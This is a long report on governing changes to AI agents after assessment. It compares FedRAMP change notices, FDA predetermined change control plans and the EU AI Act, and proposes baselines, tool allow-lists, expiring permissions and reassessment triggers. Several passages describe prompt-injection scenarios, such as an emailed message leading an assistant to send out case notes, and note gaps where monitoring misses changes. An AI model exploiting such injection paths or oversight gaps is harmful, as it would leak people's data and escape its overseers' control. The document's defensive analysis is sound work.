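Suppose a provider sells agencies an assistant that answers staff questions from public guidance. In February the provider lets the assistant read internal case notes that the service already stores. In May the assistant starts summarising emails from the public. In September it gains the ability to send automatic acknowledgements to the senders. No new outside company is involved, and the provider calls each change adaptive.

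By September the assistant has all three abilities that a prompt injection needs, so a stranger's email could make it send out case notes. The provider may have described each change accurately, but an agency would have to read all three notices together to see the danger.

FedRAMP's notification rules do not address accumulated changes or specify which earlier version of the service a provider should compare a change with. An automatic acknowledgement looks minor compared with the assistant as it was in August, but the combined change since the assessor examined the assistant is plainly transformative.

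The definitions partly support the second comparison. A transformative change is one likely to affect "existing risk determinations", which date from the last assessment or from an agency's decision to use the service. FedRAMP also calls changes that take a system away from its "intended and assessed state" "drift", although the notification rules don't use the term. Before each change, a cautious provider would compare its current inventory with the one from the last assessment. If the total difference would have been transformative as a single change, the provider would treat the next change as transformative.

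With this method, agencies get advance notice only at the last step, when the earlier steps are already in use. Despite this drawback, they would have had six weeks' warning before the assistant could send anything to strangers.

Agencies can do a similar check with old notices, since providers must keep 12 months of them available. Independent assessments are usually about a year apart, but if 14 months pass between them, the notices from the first two months may no longer be available. The April 2025 draft avoided this by requiring providers to keep notices until the next annual assessment was complete. Providers must list transformative changes in their quarterly reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary mentions no such requirement for adaptive ones.

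#### New data behind an unchanged connector

Suppose an agency has used the support agent for a year to answer questions about parking permits. Then one of its offices starts using the same ticket system for disability claims, and people attach medical records. The agent's software, connectors and permissions haven't changed, so the provider has nothing on its change list to evaluate.

FedRAMP's definition of a significant change is broad enough to cover this, because it depends on the effect on security or privacy, even if nobody altered the software. The deadlines don't suit this case, because a provider can't give 30 business days' notice of a change it discovers afterward. The agency also knows more about the change than the provider does, because the agency caused it.

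Before the new office starts using the agent, the agency should reconsider its own decision to use it. If the provider's staff put sensitive data in a folder that the agent can read, the provider can block access as soon as it finds out. Restoring access then becomes a planned change, which the provider can classify and give notice of in the usual way.

#### A tool that the agent selects itself

An agent connected to a tool server may find a new tool on the server's list and use it during a conversation, without any engineer making a change. The conversation may last less than a minute.

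An agent's choice of tool isn't a routine change, even though FedRAMP accepts that routine changes are often fully automated. Routine changes must also recur regularly, and the agent's choice depends on what a customer happens to ask, so it isn't predictable and doesn't follow a documented plan. If the tool sends tickets to a new outside company, the choice matches FedRAMP's example of a transformative change, and the provider should have notified agencies six weeks earlier. The provider also couldn't complete the notice honestly, because it must name the person who approved the change, and nobody approved it.

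The provider can comply only by preventing the agent from using tools that no one has approved. It can do this by keeping a list of permitted tools and enforcing it outside the model. The agent's choice of tools from the list is then part of normal operation, while adding a tool to the list is a change that a person has to classify and approve. Like the inventory, the list should record each tool's name, version and inputs.

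### The arguments for and against notification

The main argument for notification is that it removes the wait for approval. Under the old process, even small changes needed an official's approval unless they were routine, so providers had a reason to postpone them, including ones that improved security. Under the new rules, a provider can make an adaptive change at once and explain it within two weeks. The explanation goes to every agency customer, whereas the formal request previously went to the officials responsible for approving the change.

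Advance approval may also have protected agencies less than it seemed to. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that FedRAMP authorized a large Microsoft cloud product although the company couldn't fully explain how it protected sensitive data. That case concerned the original authorization, not a later change, but it shows that officials who can refuse a product may approve it despite serious doubts.

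The main objection is that the provider classifies its own changes. Elevate's *FedRAMP Significant Changes* explains that the effort a provider faces now depends on the kind of change. This gives the provider a reason to prefer the lighter category, since calling a change adaptive saves at least six weeks of waiting and reduces four notices to one. Even an honest provider may lean that way, because the engineers who designed a feature are probably inclined to think it safe.

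FedRAMP provides some checks on how a provider classifies a change. The provider must explain its choice in the notice and keep records of the evaluation, and an agency that disagrees can complain or stop using the service. However, if the provider misclassifies a change as adaptive, the agency sees the explanation only after the change is live, and if the provider misclassifies it as routine, the agency receives no notice.

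The April 2025 draft barred providers from beginning a transformative change until an independent assessor had reviewed it and agreed. The final rules only recommend a review, and only where a human needs to validate something. They also omit the draft's recommendation that providers automatically opt agencies out of transformative changes where possible.

Before FedRAMP wrote the draft, industry groups had argued against more review. In a December 2023 statement that FedRAMP quotes, the Cloud Service Provider Advisory Board warned that the existing review process would continue to fail as demand and functionality grew. FedRAMP's draft guidance also expected providers to employ competent security staff who could make "reasonable, defensible, and documented" decisions. These are good reasons to let providers make adaptive changes without an assessor, because such changes are so numerous, but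 they are much weaker reasons for transformative changes, which FedRAMP describes as rare. A small provider that makes one transformative change every few years could afford to have an assessor review it.

Agencies may also fail to read the notices. If an agency uses 30 cloud services and each makes 40 adaptive changes a year, it would receive 1,200 notices, or about five every working day. In a July 2024 statement that FedRAMP also quotes, the Alliance for Digital Innovation reported that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other departments for continuous monitoring. The statement predates the new notices, so it is only indirect evidence, but such agencies could easily assume that someone else is reading them. FedRAMP may not have enough staff to read them on agencies' behalf. In September 2025 it had nearly ten unfilled full-time positions and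 called hiring its biggest risk.

An agency could run software on the JSON versions to pick out the notices that mention AI, new outside companies or new permissions. Staff could then review the adaptive notices among these and check whether each change was really transformative. An agency with especially sensitive data can also use its contract to require its own approval for new connectors, as the 2025 draft expressly allowed. That would bring back some of the old delay, but only for the changes named in the contract.

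## Approving changes in advance, as medical device regulators do

FedRAMP providers classify each change when they are ready to make it, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Before a device goes on sale, its maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes the changes and the tests that each must pass. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can later release a planned change that passes its tests without asking FDA again.

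### Why learning devices strained the rules

FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker that wants to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness must generally apply again. This produced a lot of paperwork even before AI. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, count 1,678 devices that had gone through FDA's strictest route by the end of 2024, and 53,315 later applications to change them. That is about 32 per device. (The article prints 3,177, evidently a misplaced decimal point.)

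Waits for clearance matter more for software that learns from data, because it can improve whenever its maker collects more data. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that FDA took a median of 151 days to clear AI devices in 2024 through the 510(k) route. Most AI devices use this route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. With a 151-day review, a maker that retrained its model every quarter would have the next version ready before FDA had ruled on the last one.

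Learning also makes it harder to say which device FDA approved. A "locked" algorithm always gives the same output for the same input (Solaiman, 2025, *From Bench to Bedside*), so the device on sale behaves like the one FDA reviewed. An adaptive algorithm may behave differently a few months later, even though nobody has deliberately changed it.

Most makers avoid the problem by locking the model, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on overseeing medical AI. The evidence still applies to the locked software, but the software can't adapt when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients, so its accuracy may fall.

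Congress gave PCCPs a firm legal basis in December 2022. FDA had accepted some before then, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Under the law, a change consistent with an authorized plan needs no new application. FDA's current advice on writing a plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It replaced a December 2024 version and keeps the same three parts. The details and examples below come from the 2024 version. Both versions are recommendations, and a maker can choose not to have a plan.

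### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

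The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and check the changes. Its four components are managing the data, retraining the model, evaluating performance and releasing the update. The maker has to keep test data away from the people developing the model, because a model adjusted to suit the test can score well without being any better.

The protocol should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, because small losses can add up. Suppose a device detects 90% of sick patients and the protocol allows each update to lower that rate by up to three percentage points. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, the rate could fall to 75% after five updates even though every update passed.

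The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests address the risks. It also has to discuss the combined effect of all the changes and how they affect one another.

FDA suggests a table with a row for each change and four columns showing where to find its methods for data, retraining, evaluation and release. In FDA's sample, three changes share one release procedure, but each has its own evaluation method. An empty evaluation cell would show that a change has no test, a gap that is easy to miss in a long document.

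FDA authorizes a particular version of the plan. If it finds problems that the maker can't resolve, it may still authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

### Automatic and local updates

The plan has to state whether a person will be involved in releasing each change or software will make it automatically. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them. But in late 2024, FDA's Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, MedTech Dive reported. The plans FDA had accepted by then were therefore for changes that people make and check.

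The plan also has to state whether updates will be global, going to every device, or local, tailored to a particular hospital or patient. The maker has to describe the conditions that would justify a local update. After several local updates, the same product may behave differently in two hospitals, so test results from one no longer apply to the other. A company that lets customers choose their own connectors for an agent has much the same problem.

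### Changes inside and outside a plan

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, the medical purpose for which FDA authorized it. FDA also generally expects the maker to keep the same indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients, though it may accept limited exceptions such as use with an additional component. FDA's invented examples show where the limit falls:

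| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps detection within an agreed margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for primary care providers | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
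| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Better detection after retraining, and more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the monitor example, the maker follows the plan and retrains the model, then notices that the new version can also predict trouble. Its detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged. FDA still requires an application if the maker wants to advertise the new ability, because the plan contained no tests for prediction. An AI agent that gains an ability from a new model is in a similar position, except that it may start using the ability before anyone notices.

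The plan for the skin software covers smartphones that don't exist yet by specifying what their cameras must be able to do. This works because the maker can measure a new camera and then check the software's accuracy with it.

### When a change fails its tests

If a change fails, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a fault in the computer that ran the test.

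A maker can also break the plan by testing a listed change differently from how the plan specifies. In another of FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. Departing from an authorized plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can then seize it or seek a court order.

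A change that the plan doesn't cover is subject to the ordinary rules. A minor change may need only an internal record, while a significant one usually needs a new application. The maker also generally needs FDA's authorization to widen the plan. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 document, adds that a plan applies only to the version of the device it was authorized with. If the maker significantly changes the device in a way the plan doesn't cover, it has to establish the plan again.

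FDA is less firm about undoing an update that goes wrong after release. In an appendix to the guidance, it asks whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for restoring the previous version, "if applicable".

A company that wants to show that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare it with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. The company can use the updated version for comparison only after FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

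### How many devices have a plan

Published counts of PCCPs disagree. Almarie and colleagues read FDA's public summaries and found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found a much lower share. They used FDA's databases and counted 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Carvalho and colleagues report only 15 plans for all AI devices up to the end of 2024.

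*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans. FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, so it cleared at most 12 in 2024. Almarie and colleagues, however, counted 15 radiology devices with plans in 2024.

The most likely explanation is that FDA's records are inconsistent. The preprint's researchers had to resolve a discrepancy between FDA's database and the device's own summary for nine of the 34 devices. The safest conclusion is that between one in 20 and one in six recent AI devices has a plan. The number of radiology devices with a plan seems to be growing.

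Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that makers face barriers that nobody has yet identified. One barrier may be that a plan can cover only the changes a maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 paper on European law, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate later changes when they apply. Some makers may also not intend to change their models much.

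Hospitals can't always find out what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of plans had public information on all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. According to the radiology preprint, none of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of decline that would trigger retraining. None of these studies measured whether devices with plans were safer or more accurate.

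### The Fibresolve update

The maker of Fibresolve has published the results of an update that it made under a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from chest CT scans. FDA authorized the first version in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), whose team developed the second version, describe it in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

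Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If this information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The change resembles one of FDA's examples of a suitable modification, which is adding age as an input.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres. Specialists had reached a final diagnosis for each patient, with surgical tissue available in 94.7% of cases, and 83 patients had the disease. Version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1, which were to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly rule out more than 80% of those without it (specificity). The plan also required evidence that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each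 measure.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with detailed scans | 55.0% | 57.5% | +2.5 (interval not reported) |
| Specificity, 137 patients with detailed scans | 82.5% | 84.5% | +2.0 (interval not reported) |

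Version 2 passed. The published totals imply that the versions disagreed about ten patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. This is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to show that version 2 is better, and the researchers claim only a modest improvement that could be due to chance. The software still used version 1 for 29 patients who had no breathing measurement.

The test has two weaknesses. First, it used the same 300 patients whose results supported the original authorization. The researchers didn't train either version on them, but the team already knew how version 1 had performed on this group when it designed version 2. In its guidance, FDA asks makers how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data, and a fresh group of patients would have been more convincing. Second, the data dates from 2005 to 2018, so the results are weak evidence of how either version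 performs on today's scanners.

The 10-point margin was also generous, since it would have allowed a version with a true sensitivity of 32%, compared with version 1's 41%. The protection from approving a plan in advance therefore depends on how strict its pass marks are.

### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

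The Act explicitly allows systems that continue to learn after they go on the market to change without a substantial modification, if the provider determined the changes in advance, at the time of the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Carvalho and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't make clear which changes a provider can include. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification.

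The exception may not fit an agent that gains connectors while its model stays the same, because it isn't obviously a system that continues to learn. The provider could still argue that a connector described in the first assessment was "planned" and so falls outside the general definition. That argument would be weak if the assessment said only something like "we will connect further systems as customers need them". An ordinary customer-support agent is probably not high-risk, so neither rule would apply to it.

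The Act's original timetable applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) discusses an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission's proposal for that law set later limits of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Many older guides still give the original dates, so providers should take the binding ones from the amended Act.

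A change to an AI device can also require a new assessment under the EU's separate medical device law, and the Commission has proposed adding PCCPs to that law. On 6 August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which has the same three parts as FDA's guidance and also limits changes to those within the device's original intended use.

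### A permitted range for one kind of connector

An assessor could approve changes to an AI agent in much the same way, by agreeing on a permitted range of future states and the tests that each must pass. Device regulators offer little direct precedent. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, the kind of model that agents run on.

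The draft below is for the support agent and covers only one type of connector, a read-only link to a folder of product documents. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Limit or test |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answering customers' questions about their orders and products |
| Data classes | Published manuals, warranty terms and delivery rules; no personal data, passwords or contracts |
| Permissions | The agent's own account can read up to five named folders and nothing else in the same storage; only named staff can add or edit files |
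| Access test | Sign in as the agent and try to open 50 places outside the folder. To pass, none may open |
| Content test | Scan every file before the agent can read it, including files that staff add later. To pass, a file must contain no personal data or passwords |
| Attack test | Hide instructions in test documents and make 300 attempts to extract customer data, with all the agent's connectors switched on. To pass, none may succeed |
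| Quality test | Ask 500 past questions. To pass, the share of correct answers may be at most 3 points lower than for the version the assessor examined |
| Rollback | Remove the agent's access within an hour of a failure and delete any copies it made; rehearse this before launch |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the model, the agent's other permissions or its purpose changes |

The shared drive with the refund spreadsheet would have failed the access test, because the agent's account could open every folder on it. The content test also covers files added later, though a scanner can miss a name in a photograph.

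The attack test needs 300 attempts because a shorter test could easily miss a low success rate. If an attack worked 1% of the time and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that attacks of the kinds tried work less than 1% of the time. That may not be enough, because an attacker who can send 1,000 tickets could still expect up to ten successes. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 attempts. Attackers may also invent methods that the test doesn't include.

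The company must not repeat a failed test until the agent passes. At a true rate of 1%, the agent has a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. FDA's rule on repeated tests is worth copying. The company should find and fix the cause of a failure, then use new attacks for the next test.

An assessor who approves this range concludes only that the limits and tests suit this type of connector. At the next audit, the assessor checks whether the company kept to the limits and ran the tests. The dated list in the audit report should therefore mark the folders that only the company has tested.

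The range would also need some legal force. FDA can act against a maker that departs from its plan, but nobody has that power over an ordinary support agent. Customers could get some of this protection by writing the range into their contracts and requiring the vendor to tell them about each new folder and ask them before going beyond the range.

### Agents without a narrow purpose

The most serious objection to using this method for agents is that many have no narrow intended use. The FDA can tell that detecting a collapsed lung is a different purpose from checking a feeding tube. But if a company describes its assistant's purpose as "helping staff with their work", almost no change falls outside it.

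Even AI medical devices are sometimes advertised as doing more than they were cleared to do. Almarie and colleagues cite a review that found this for nearly one-fifth of those on the US market. The reviewers at least had a specific cleared use for each device to compare with its advertising.

A company can partly replace a statement of intended use with limits on data and permissions. A rule such as "This assistant cannot open personnel files" is definite whatever the assistant's purpose, and software outside the model can enforce it. Such rules are enough for an auditor to test whether the assistant leaks data or exceeds its permissions.

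Fibresolve's developers could measure sensitivity because the software has one task with a known right answer. A general assistant has no single task, so testing whether it does its job well is not enough. The company would have to choose particular tasks, such as summarising contracts, and set a pass mark for each. An assessor could approve ranges for those tasks and leave other tasks out of the approval. The support agent's purpose is narrow enough for this method to work fairly well. For an assistant that staff can use for anything, an assessor can approve limits on access in advance but can't honestly approve its performance.

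### How wide the range can be

A range of pre-approved changes that covers only a few identical folders saves little work, but a wide one may be impossible to test. If a company may switch on any combination of ten optional connectors, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. If each connector can be off, read-only or able to write, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

The company doesn't have to test all of these, because it will use very few of them. If it adds ten connectors one at a time, it enters ten new states and can test each before release. At 300 attacks per state, that is 3,000 attacks over the whole period, which software can run. The assessor approves the tests in advance, as FDA does.

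It is harder to know whether tests written today will suit a connector that nobody has seen. Tests written in advance worked for the skin software because a camera's specifications are a good guide to whether the software will work with it. A folder of published manuals is also easy to describe and check. "Any business system" is much harder to describe and check, because it could include a billing system that lets the agent issue refunds, which would need tests on payment limits that make no sense for manuals.

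A company should therefore ask for a separate range for each common type of connector and send everything else to the assessor. Suppose it adds ten connectors in a year, eight of which are document folders. With a range for document folders, it could add those eight without waiting for the assessor, who could spend the time saved on the two unusual ones. If all ten were different, writing the ranges would take longer than assessing the connectors one by one. Device makers may make little use of advance approval partly for the same reason.

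### Changes that are safe only separately

Suppose a company has an internal assistant that reads general office documents. An assessor approves one range for confidential folders and another for web search. The company tests the confidential folders while the assistant has no way to send information out of the company, and it tests web search on a copy of the assistant with no access to confidential information. Both pass. Once the company switches on both, the assistant can send confidential text to an outside search company in a search query, even without an attacker.

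FDA addresses this problem by requiring the maker to consider the changes together in its impact assessment. IMDRF likewise asks for an analysis of the benefits and risks of carrying out the plan "in part and as a whole". A device maker with three planned changes has only three pairs to check, but an AI system with ten connectors has 45, and some dangerous combinations involve three or more connectors.

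Testing each addition with all the existing connectors switched on would help, but the company also has to test for the right failure. It might check whether web search gives accurate answers and never examine the queries. The assessor should therefore set limits on what the agent as a whole can do. For example, an assistant with access to confidential folders might be barred from searching the web unless a filter outside the model checks every query. The company would apply that limit to each addition, whichever range it belonged to.

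Changes outside the range can still affect changes that passed. For example, a supplier may update a hosted model, a risk Khan and Saeed also warn about for medical systems. The draft range therefore expires when the model changes. If the company rents its model, it should ask the supplier for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn. Otherwise, it might keep adding folders under a range that had already expired.

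## Checking between assessments whether the system has outgrown its scope

A permitted range that ends when the model changes protects customers only if someone notices the change. Software can check for changes every night, far more often than an assessor can visit. But the company under assessment normally runs that software, so customers also need to know how often an independent assessor checks the system and what would prompt an earlier check.

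### Comparing the live system with the assessed one

The comparison needs a baseline, which is a stored copy of the inventory as it stood when the assessor examined the system. For an AI agent, the baseline should include:

- each connector, with its network address and the version of the server behind it
- the account that each connector uses, and what that account can open or change
- every tool's name, description and inputs
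- the classes of data in each source, such as public articles, customer records or bank details
- the model's supplier and version, and the kinds of input it accepts

Each night a program collects the same facts from the live system. Anything it finds that isn't in the baseline is unassessed growth. For long entries such as tool descriptions, the program can compare hashes, which are short strings computed from a text that change if anyone alters a single character. Hashes are quick to compare, but correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash just as adding a new input does, so the program should also keep the full text to let a person see what changed.

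If the program reads only the agent's settings, it will miss a connector that somebody set up elsewhere. The systems that hold the data are a better source, because each can usually list the accounts and tokens that have access to it. For the support agent, the customer database might list an old test key that doesn't appear in any settings file.

The company also needs two baselines, one listing what it has approved and one listing what the assessor has examined. If it kept only one baseline and added a connector it approved in March, the nightly comparison would show no difference, although no assessor had seen the connector. A difference from the approved list means that someone bypassed the change process, while a difference from the assessed list shows how much of the system the audit no longer covers. The assessor should keep a copy of the assessed list so that nobody at the company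 can edit it unnoticed.

### Refusing unlisted connections

A nightly comparison finds a connector only after it is live. If people add connectors at random times, each one runs for about 12 hours on average before it is found, which is long enough for an agent to copy a whole folder. The company can prevent this by having software outside the model block any connection that isn't on the approved list.

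Refusal by default is an established security practice. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lists the controls that an assessor must examine every year for services with the older Rev5 certification. For Classes C and D, the list includes blocking network traffic unless an exception permits it, and running only authorized software. The Class B list omits both but includes the inventory of components.

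For an agent, the software should check each tool's address, version and inputs as well as its name, and refuse the connection if any of them differs. A harmless update by a supplier can then stop the agent until someone approves the update. For read-only tools that handle public information, the company might reasonably choose an alert instead.

### Permissions that expire

A company can also give each permission an end date, so that access stops unless someone renews it. *CreepScope* tested this over a few steps of a simulated task, but the same idea works over months.

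Suppose staff add two connections a month, each permission lasts three months, and staff renew a third of the permissions that come up. The average connection then lasts 4.5 months, and the number of live connections settles at about nine. Without expiry there would be 24 after a year and 48 after two. Expiry limits the number much less if staff renew most permissions. If they renewed 90%, the average connection would last 30 months and the number would climb towards 60.

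People tend to renew access when the form makes renewal easy and refusal risky. It helps to show them when the agent last used the permission, and to let unused permissions lapse without asking anyone.

### What each measure catches

| Measure | New connector | New data behind an old connector | Memory or training | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the baseline | Finds it within a day | Misses it without a scan of the files | Finds a new store, but not new items in it | Finds a new tool or version, but not a silent update |
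| Refusal by default | Blocks it | Misses it | Blocks a new store | Blocks a new tool |
| Expiring permissions | Ends it if nobody renews | Misses it while the permission lasts | Can delete old memories, but can't undo training | Works only if approval ends with the model version |
| Scans of files and memory | Misses it | Finds what the scanner recognises | Finds sensitive notes in memory | Misses it |
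| Nightly test tasks | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds abilities that the tasks cover |

The test tasks are meant to detect silent updates, in which a supplier replaces a hosted model but keeps its name. Each night the company could show the support agent a picture of an invented passport and ask for the number. If the agent starts giving the right number, it can probably also read the real passports in old tickets.

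Only scanning does much to detect new data behind an old connector, and it makes mistakes. Suppose staff save 10,000 files a month in folders that an agent can read, and 40 of them contain personal data. A scanner that recognises 95% of those 40 files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 38 correct alerts and 100 false ones. Somebody would have to review nearly 140 files a month, and the scanner would still miss two that contain personal data.

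Scanners also detect sensitive data more reliably in tables than in ordinary prose. A scanner will probably flag a salary spreadsheet because its names and amounts are in columns, but it may well miss a sentence in meeting notes that mentions plans to dismiss a colleague in June.

Under the draft permitted range for document folders, only named staff could add files, and the agent couldn't access a new file until it had been scanned. Neither measure works for the support agent's ticket system, because customers must be able to send messages and expect quick answers. There, the scanner should look for classes of data that aren't in the baseline, such as medical records.

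### How the interval between reviews matters

All these checks can run daily, but an independent review can't. Suppose new connections arrive at a steady rate of λ a month and an assessor reviews all of them every T months. Just before a review, λT connections are waiting. Just after it none are, so the average is λT/2. At two connections a month:

| Independent review | Unreviewed just before the review | Unreviewed on average | Average wait for each connection |
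|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 24 | 12 | 6 months |
| Quarterly | 6 | 3 | 6 weeks |
| Monthly | 2 | 1 | 2 weeks |

These figures assume that the assessor finishes instantly. If customers receive the report a month after the date it covers, each figure rises by two, so quarterly review leaves eight connections unreviewed at worst and five on average.

The figures also give all connections equal weight, although a link to public manuals matters much less than one to bank details. Suppose three of the year's 24 connections reach sensitive data. Under quarterly review, each goes unreviewed for 1.5 months on average, or 4.5 months in total. If the company instead keeps the yearly review but calls the assessor back to examine each sensitive connection within two weeks, the total falls to about 1.5 months. The assessor still makes four visits a year, but three of them are short. Regular reviews alone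 would have to be monthly to achieve the same result.

The weakness of this approach is that the company has to recognise which connections are sensitive. Any that it wrongly calls harmless must wait an average of six months for the yearly review. If it misses one of the three, the total rises to seven months, which is worse than under quarterly review. In this example, the trigger does better than quarterly review only if the company misses fewer than about 18% of sensitive connections. A company that isn't sure of its classifications should combine the trigger with a shorter interval between scheduled reviews.

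### Writing the triggers

A reassessment trigger is a stated event or threshold that requires an independent assessor to look again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* ask for independent audits at least once every 12 months, and also in response to "significant changes or emerging risks". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to ask whether a model's risk profile determines how often and how deeply the company audits it. These are sensible principles, but a company could interpret "significant" to suit itself, so customers should ask for a more definite list. For the support agent, an assessor might have to return when:

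- the agent can read a class of protected data that isn't in the assessed baseline
- the agent can change records or send information out through a system that the assessor hasn't examined
- the company changes model supplier, or a test task reveals a new ability
- more than five data sources have had no independent examination
- 12 months have passed since the last assessment

The limit of five is meant to catch small additions that nobody would consider significant on their own. The agent reaches it sooner when it grows faster. At two new sources a month, it passes the limit after three months, and at six a month, after one. The company should count the data sources the agent can reach rather than its connectors, because a single connector to a gateway can give it access to 20 systems.

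New data that arrives through an existing connector doesn't appear on the company's change list, so the first trigger depends on the scanner. The contract should also specify who informs the assessor. If alerts go only to the company, the person who added a connector may also decide whether it needs a review. Automatically copying the assessor on each alert would help prevent this and takes very little effort.

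### FedRAMP's Ongoing Certification

FedRAMP renamed its checks between assessments from "continuous monitoring" to Ongoing Certification because, it says, the old term had become "synonymous with 'vulnerability scans'" for most people involved. The new requirements are much broader, and a provider that fails to meet them loses its certification. Agencies must still do continuous monitoring of their own systems, so the old term is still used for the part they share with providers.

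FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires a provider to send agencies an Ongoing Certification Report every three months. For Classes B to D, the report summarises transformative changes, vulnerabilities the provider has accepted, and changes to the certification documents, including those planned for at least the next three months. Adaptive changes aren't a required item, though one that alters the documents should still appear. The provider must also list any security incidents reportable under FedRAMP's rules, or attest that there were none.

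Providers with Class C or D certifications must hold a live meeting about the report every quarter, while FedRAMP only recommends one for Class B. Agencies can ask questions, but the provider decides which parts of the report to discuss. Every agency must read each report and consider whether the changes affect the risk it accepted. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), published as a preview in May, would also require an agency to tell FedRAMP if concerns about a report may lead it to stop using the service.

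FedRAMP describes the change to quarterly reports as a move away from monthly submissions full of documents. An agency that relied only on the quarterly report could therefore wait longer for information than before. The separate change notices are meant to prevent that delay.

In December 2026, the quarterly reports are compulsory only for new 20x certifications. Existing 20x services must start reporting on 1 January 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment. Existing Rev5 services must start on 2 April 2027, with a grace period until 1 October.

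#### Automatic checks and the yearly assessor

FedRAMP also expects providers to check their own security much more often than they report on it. Under *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, its pilot rules for 20x, a secure provider "persistently and automatically" validates that its security policies work as expected. An independent assessor then examines the security measures and the provider's methods of checking them, and the provider must include the findings unaltered in its authorization data.

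The 2026 rules distinguish verification, which shows that a measure is in place, from validation, which shows that it works. In FedRAMP's example, a provider verifies that it has configured its firewalls to block traffic, then validates that they actually block it. For an agent, verification would show that a list of approved tools exists, and validation would show that the software blocked a tool that wasn't on it.

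The provider produces this evidence all year, but the independent assessment happens only once a year for Classes B to D. The assessor must examine the technical measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and not just screenshots. A 20x assessment must cover all of FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators, the security outcomes measured by this newer certification. A Rev5 assessment must cover a fixed list of controls every year and the rest at least once every three years, although FedRAMP would prefer assessors to examine them all each time. A monitoring control outside the yearly list could therefore go up to three years without an independent examination.

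### Surveillance of ISO certificates

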